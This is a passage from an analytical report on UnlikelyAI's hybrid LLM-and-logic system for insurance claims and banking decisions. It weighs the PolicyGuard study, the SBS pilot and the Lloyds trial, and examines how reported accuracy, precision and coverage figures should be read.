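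PolicyGuard, a system from three researchers at Fujitsu, is much closer to a Policy Tree. It translates a company's policy once, in advance, into logical rules and narrow true-or-false questions. For each contract, an LLM answers the questions and Z3 applies the rules. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) tested the system by checking five contracts against each of 95 guidelines from one company's handbook for reviewing NDAs, which gave 475 decisions. The company's legal team verified the correct answers.

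PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time, while the same LLM, GPT-4.1, was right 75.8% of the time when asked directly. Approving everything would have scored 86.5%, higher than the direct answers, but would have found no breaches. The study therefore also reports F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a system finds most of the breaches and raises few false alarms. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 and direct prompting 42.2. The LLM alone raised far too many false alarms. On one contract, only about a quarter of the breaches it reported were real, compared with nearly three quarters for PolicyGuard.

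PolicyGuard was also more consistent than direct prompting. It gave the right answer in all ten repeated runs for 92.1% of cases, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting. This consistency would matter to an insurer that has to treat similar claims the same way.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from logic. PolicyGuard first rewrites each guideline to spell out what counts as a breach. When Malik and colleagues gave the LLM this clearer wording along with the original, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total gain. The rest came from the narrow questions and the solver. The study doesn't separate their effects, so an LLM that answered the same questions and then drew its own conclusion might have done almost as well, though it would probably have been less consistent.

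Newer LLMs also narrow the gap. On a smaller set of 160 decisions, the researchers compared PolicyGuard with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, which simply read the guidelines. Cowork running Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0% of the time, while PolicyGuard running Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and smaller model, was right 87.1% of the time, a difference of about three decisions. Opus 4.6 is well behind Anthropic's current models. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test because the contracts and guidelines are confidential.

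The studies favour translating a policy once and asking narrow questions about each case, as UnlikelyAI does, over translating everything again for each case. In *Know Your Limits* the solver helped only the model that translated best, so stronger LLMs may improve hybrids as well as LLMs used alone. The studies therefore don't support a simple forecast that better LLMs will make hybrids pointless. The hybrids' accuracy advantage could still become too small to be worth paying for, and customers would then buy them mainly for consistency and a record of the rules.

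### Who gains if hybrids work

Large AI companies can combine LLMs with symbolic software themselves. Anthropic has already done so on a much harder task than an insurance policy. Its *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of formal logic that prove 29,500 intermediate theorems. The neural network wrote the proof and the symbolic program checked it, so the combination is a hybrid in Belle and Marcus's sense.

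Lean has checked the 13 million lines of the proof, so a person needs to confirm only that the final statement and the definitions it uses express Fermat's theorem. But in a translated insurance policy, someone who understands the policy has to check almost every line this way, and Anthropic's achievement doesn't make that work much easier.

That leaves room for a specialist, but not obviously for UnlikelyAI. Amazon already sells a tool for checking answers against translated policies, and The Innovator lists EY and IBM among the large companies working on hybrids. PolicyGuard is perhaps more worrying for the firm, because three researchers built it from LLMs that anyone can rent and a solver that anyone can download. Tunstall-Pedoe avoids the cost of training a massive model by relying on other companies' LLMs, but so can his competitors. A lasting advantage would more likely come from things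 that take time to build, such as a large stock of policies that experts have already translated and corrected, or insurers' trust after years of accurate decisions.

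## Products, customers and reported results

UnlikelyAI did not announce any work for the insurance industry until June 2025. Its first product, according to Welcome to the Jungle, was Crossword Genius, an app containing the crossword solver Ross. Users can photograph a newspaper crossword and ask Ross for a hint, an explanation or an attempt at the whole grid. The app has 72 ratings on the App Store, averaging 4.8 out of 5, which suggests that it is well liked but has a small audience.

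A cryptic clue contains a definition of the answer and wordplay that leads to the same word. One of Tunstall-Pedoe's examples is "Army abandoning base to seize a treasure", for a five-letter answer. "Horde" (army) loses its last letter, and putting an "a" inside what remains makes "hoard" (treasure). Ross can show steps like these, and the user can see that the definition and the wordplay give the same word. An insurance claim has no second way to confirm the answer, so a clear explanation is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

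In September 2024 Tom Mason, then the firm's chief technology officer, told Smith (2024) that the product it was refining with its one early partner would cross-reference data from different places, draw inferences and cite its sources. The first deployment it made public, nine months later, had the narrower job of deciding insurance claims.

### The SBS pilot

SBS Insurance Services handles claims for UK household insurers, in categories such as travel and consumer goods, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *SBS Insurance Services*. In a June 2025 announcement printed by Insurance Edge, UnlikelyAI and SBS said that a pilot had automated 40% of test claims with 99% accuracy, compared with about 52% for LLMs. Recamara's *SBS Insurance Services' pilot project with alternative AI system* attributed the results to the two companies. The announcement left out how many claims they tested, who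 decided the right answers and which LLMs scored 52%.

Some coverage also left out the word "test". TechInformed reported that the system had automated 40% of SBS's digital claims, which sounds as if it was already deciding real customers' claims.

The companies also announced a 99% cut in miscategorised claims. This is probably the same comparison in another form, since going from 48% wrong to 1% wrong is a cut of about 98%. A 99% cut in the errors of SBS's own staff would be much more impressive, but the companies didn't give the staff's error rate.

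UnlikelyAI had also given the same claims to several LLMs, including DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama. They marked between 8% and 46% of the claims as covered, depending on the model. About one time in ten, the same model gave a different answer when given the same claim again.

That range is informative even without the right answers. If one model accepts 8 claims out of 100 and another accepts 46, they disagree on at least 38. Each claim is a yes-or-no question, so one model must be wrong whenever they disagree, and their error rates average at least 19%. An insurer would pick the better model, though, and the range doesn't show how good that one was. These models are also well out of date. The changing answers are easier to believe, because PolicyGuard independently found similar inconsistency when GPT-4.1 was prompted directly.

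SBS seems to have kept the system after the pilot. The Innovator, summarising a case study on UnlikelyAI's website, reported that SBS was using the system to process thousands of claims a month. SBS had tried LLMs first, but their explanations weren't good enough for regulators. This is the best public evidence that a named company relies on the product, though it comes from UnlikelyAI itself.

The reported results had improved by 2026. TechRound's *14. UnlikelyAI*, a profile written partly in the company's own voice, reports end-to-end automation of 50% of digital claims, 99% precision and a 1.7-fold increase in claims handlers' productivity.

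The productivity figure is close to what automation alone would produce. If software decides 40% of claims and staff work through the other 60% at their old speed, the same staff can get through 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, times as many claims. At 50% automation the figure would be 2, although the automated claims were probably the quicker ones, which would lower it. So 1.7 is believable, but it may just reflect the automation rate, and it doesn't mean that staff decide their own share any faster.

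### What the percentages measure

A system that can respond "don't know" needs at least two figures to describe its performance: how often it answers and how often those answers are right.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Cases decided ÷ all cases |
| **Accuracy on decided cases** | Correct decisions ÷ cases decided |
| **Accuracy on all cases** | Correct decisions ÷ all cases |
| **Precision of "covered"** | Correct "covered" answers ÷ all "covered" answers |

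The 99% figure for SBS appears to be accuracy on decided cases, since The Innovator describes it as accuracy "on definitive answers". If SBS received 1,000 claims, a system with 40% coverage would decide 400 of them, about 396 correctly and 4 wrongly, and refer the other 600 to staff. It would therefore decide about 39.6% of all claims correctly.

An LLM that answers all 1,000 claims with 52% accuracy gets 520 right, compared with UnlikelyAI's 396. But staff can't tell which 480 answers are wrong, so they have to check all 1,000, and the LLM saves them almost no work. UnlikelyAI's 400 decisions do save work because they include only four mistakes, which an insurer can accept without checking every claim.

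Even so, the 99% and 52% figures are not directly comparable if the LLM had to answer every claim, because its figure would then include the 600 that UnlikelyAI passed to staff, which were presumably the hardest. Some of those may have lacked a fact needed to decide them, so the right response was to ask the customer for it. An LLM that could only answer yes or no would get all of these wrong. If there were 300 such claims, the LLM's 520 correct answers came from the other 700, and its accuracy on claims that could be decided was 74%.

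A fair test would let the LLM abstain too. The testers could run each claim through it several times and accept an answer only when every run agreed, adjusting the number of runs until the LLM also decided about 400 claims. If UnlikelyAI got 4 of its claims wrong, the rules would clearly be worth paying for if the LLM got 40 wrong, but an insurer might prefer the cheaper system if the LLM got only 6 wrong. The LLM should be a current model with access to the full policy, and none of the claims should have been used to write or correct the rules. Experienced claims handlers could decide the right answers without knowing which system gave which answer. SBS's ordinary staff could also decide the same claims, to show how often people get them wrong.

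The choice between accuracy and precision matters because precision on "covered" answers leaves out customers who are wrongly refused. Suppose the system answers "covered" to 300 of its 400 claims and "not covered" to 100. With 99% precision on "covered", it wrongly pays three people. It could also wrongly refuse ten people without changing that precision, but its accuracy on decided cases would fall to about 97%.

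UnlikelyAI may not intend any such distinction at SBS. The 2025 announcement reported 99% accuracy, while TechRound later reported 99% precision for the same pilot. Tom Fairey, the firm's chief growth officer, gave a third version, telling Insurance Times that the system answers only when it is "at least 99% certain". That threshold is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its own certainty. A lower threshold would normally raise coverage and let in more errors. The rise from 40% to 50% could therefore reflect a better system, a lower threshold or an easier mix of claims.

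### The Lloyds experiment

Lloyds Banking Group announced its work with UnlikelyAI in July 2025 and described it as a "proof of concept experiment" in its Innovation Sandbox, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Partners With UnlikelyAI To Test Groundbreaking AI Technology* (2025). The bank planned to use the technology alongside its existing AI platforms. Finextra also reported a test, and Tunstall-Pedoe referred to "pilot programmes" with Lloyds and SBS in an interview with Maddyness. The Innovator calls Lloyds a customer, which could be technically right because a bank may pay for a trial, but a reader would probably take it to mean that Lloyds runs part of its business on the software.

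According to the TechRound profile, UnlikelyAI reached 94.9% accuracy and 98.1% precision on a "regulated financial task" for Lloyds, while GPT-5 reached 70.3% accuracy. In TechRound (2026), a member of TechRound's marketing staff then cited the two accuracy figures as a reason to admire the firm. Lloyds does not appear to have published the figures itself.

The profile doesn't name the task or give the sample size, the prompts or how abstentions were scored. The sample size is probably the least important of these, because chance would rarely produce a gap of almost 25 points even on 100 questions. The scoring of abstentions matters a great deal. If they count as errors, UnlikelyAI must have decided at least 94.9% of the cases, far more than at SBS. Otherwise, it might have decided only half of them while GPT-5 attempted them all.

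The prompts could matter nearly as much. In the PolicyGuard study, clearer prompts alone removed nearly half of the hybrid's lead. The study makes the Lloyds result plausible but suggests a better prompt could have narrowed the gap. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with newer models, so the Lloyds result is a poor guide to what a bank would gain today.

Nobody seems to have announced an outcome of the trial. QA Financial treats it as earlier work and quotes Ranil Boteju, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, saying that UnlikelyAI's approach "allowed us to test innovative new features" that were transparent and reliable. The quote is very weak evidence that the trial went well, because it is almost word for word what Boteju said when the trial was announced, with "will allow" changed to "allowed".

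Lloyds has adopted generative AI from other suppliers on a large scale. It deployed more than 50 generative AI systems in 2025 and put their value at about £50m, according to Banking Exchange's *Lloyds Says GenAI Delivered £50m of Value in 2025*. About 20,000 employees use Athena, an internal search tool. Microsoft reports that Lloyds has rolled out 40,000 licences for the Copilot assistant, that 97% of the licence holders are active, and that the bank is now introducing AI agents across the company.

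Most of these tools help employees find information or write code, and an employee can notice a bad answer before it reaches a customer. UnlikelyAI is aiming at decisions that no person checks, so Lloyds's use of these tools doesn't mean it rejected UnlikelyAI. But Lloyds is a large counterexample to Tunstall-Pedoe's claim, made to Maddyness, that the flaws of LLMs were "insurmountable barriers to adoption" in regulated industries. The bank also plans a full rollout of a generative AI financial assistant for customers in its mobile app.

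### From trials to a platform

In late 2025 UnlikelyAI opened a research lab in Holborn, London, under Callum Hackett, an Oxford academic who works on linguistics and AI. Hackett told TechRound that the lab would build public benchmarks so that companies could assess AI systems against their own needs. In its first year the lab was to focus on proving accuracy and building transparent systems. A benchmark of realistic policies and claims, scored separately for coverage and accuracy, would let outsiders check the kind of result reported for SBS and Lloyds, and would be more convincing if someone outside the firm chose the claims.

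Hackett also said that LLMs were "approaching their scaling limits". That looks wrong a year later, given how much the leading models have improved on tests such as AA-Omniscience.

The firm's job advertisements give a less polished picture of the business than its announcements. In *Senior Software Engineer* (2026), from April, UnlikelyAI wrote that unnamed major banks and accountancy firms were already using its products. It was moving from custom work for each customer to a public API, which other companies' software can call directly. About a week earlier, in *Customer Success & Sales Executive* (2026), it was looking for someone with 6 to 12 months' experience to find prospects and "develop early customer relationships". The two advertisements are compatible if a few large customers are using the product and the firm has only begun to look for many more.

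The accountancy work may be a better fit for the technology than insurance. The firm's software combines decision trees with LLMs that extract evidence from documents, to catch errors in financial reports that human reviewers miss. UnlikelyAI has also advertised for a *Subject Matter Expert* who can check how companies classify leases under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard. Each insurer has its own policies, but thousands of companies follow the same accounting standard, so UnlikelyAI could translate it once, have experts correct it and sell the result to many firms. A competitor could do the same, since the standard is public.

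The April advertisement also lists a team of around 30, half the number in 2024, which helps to explain how the firm has lasted since its 2022 seed round. Unlikely Artificial Intelligence Limited, the company behind the crossword app, must file annual accounts at Companies House, the UK's public register. Such accounts are a better guide to a firm's finances than its announcements, although small companies have been able to leave out their revenue.

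Two executives joined in 2026 to turn the trials into a larger business. Rakesh Harji, the new chief operating officer, had been the first employee of the payments company Zilch and helped it grow to a $2.2bn valuation, according to *UnlikelyAI Appoints Rakesh Harji as Chief Operating Officer* (Faraday Partners, 2026). Graham French, previously at Ada Health, Amazon and Meta, became chief technology officer after advising the firm since 2023. In *UnlikelyAI bolsters leadership team* (Bdaily, 2026), French said he wanted customers to be able to adopt the platform "largely themselves". That would be a big change, because someone still has to check each translated policy, and customers would do more of that checking without UnlikelyAI's engineers.

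In the same article, Tunstall-Pedoe said that businesses were finding their AI tools "can't get past the pilot stage". UnlikelyAI's own work at Lloyds has not got past that stage, as far as anyone has announced. The firm does not appear to have named another major customer from late June, when the article appeared, to late September 2026.

Unlikely AI has won several awards. Insurance Times gave it a prize for claims technology in 2025. In June 2026 the National AI Awards named it AI Innovation of the Year and Tunstall-Pedoe the Alan Turing Innovator of the Year, and FinTech Global picked it from more than 2,000 companies for a list of 100. The company says it submitted entries for the Insurance Times and National AI Awards. Judges in such competitions may ask hard questions, but they seldom rerun a company's tests, so the awards add little to the evidence that the software works.
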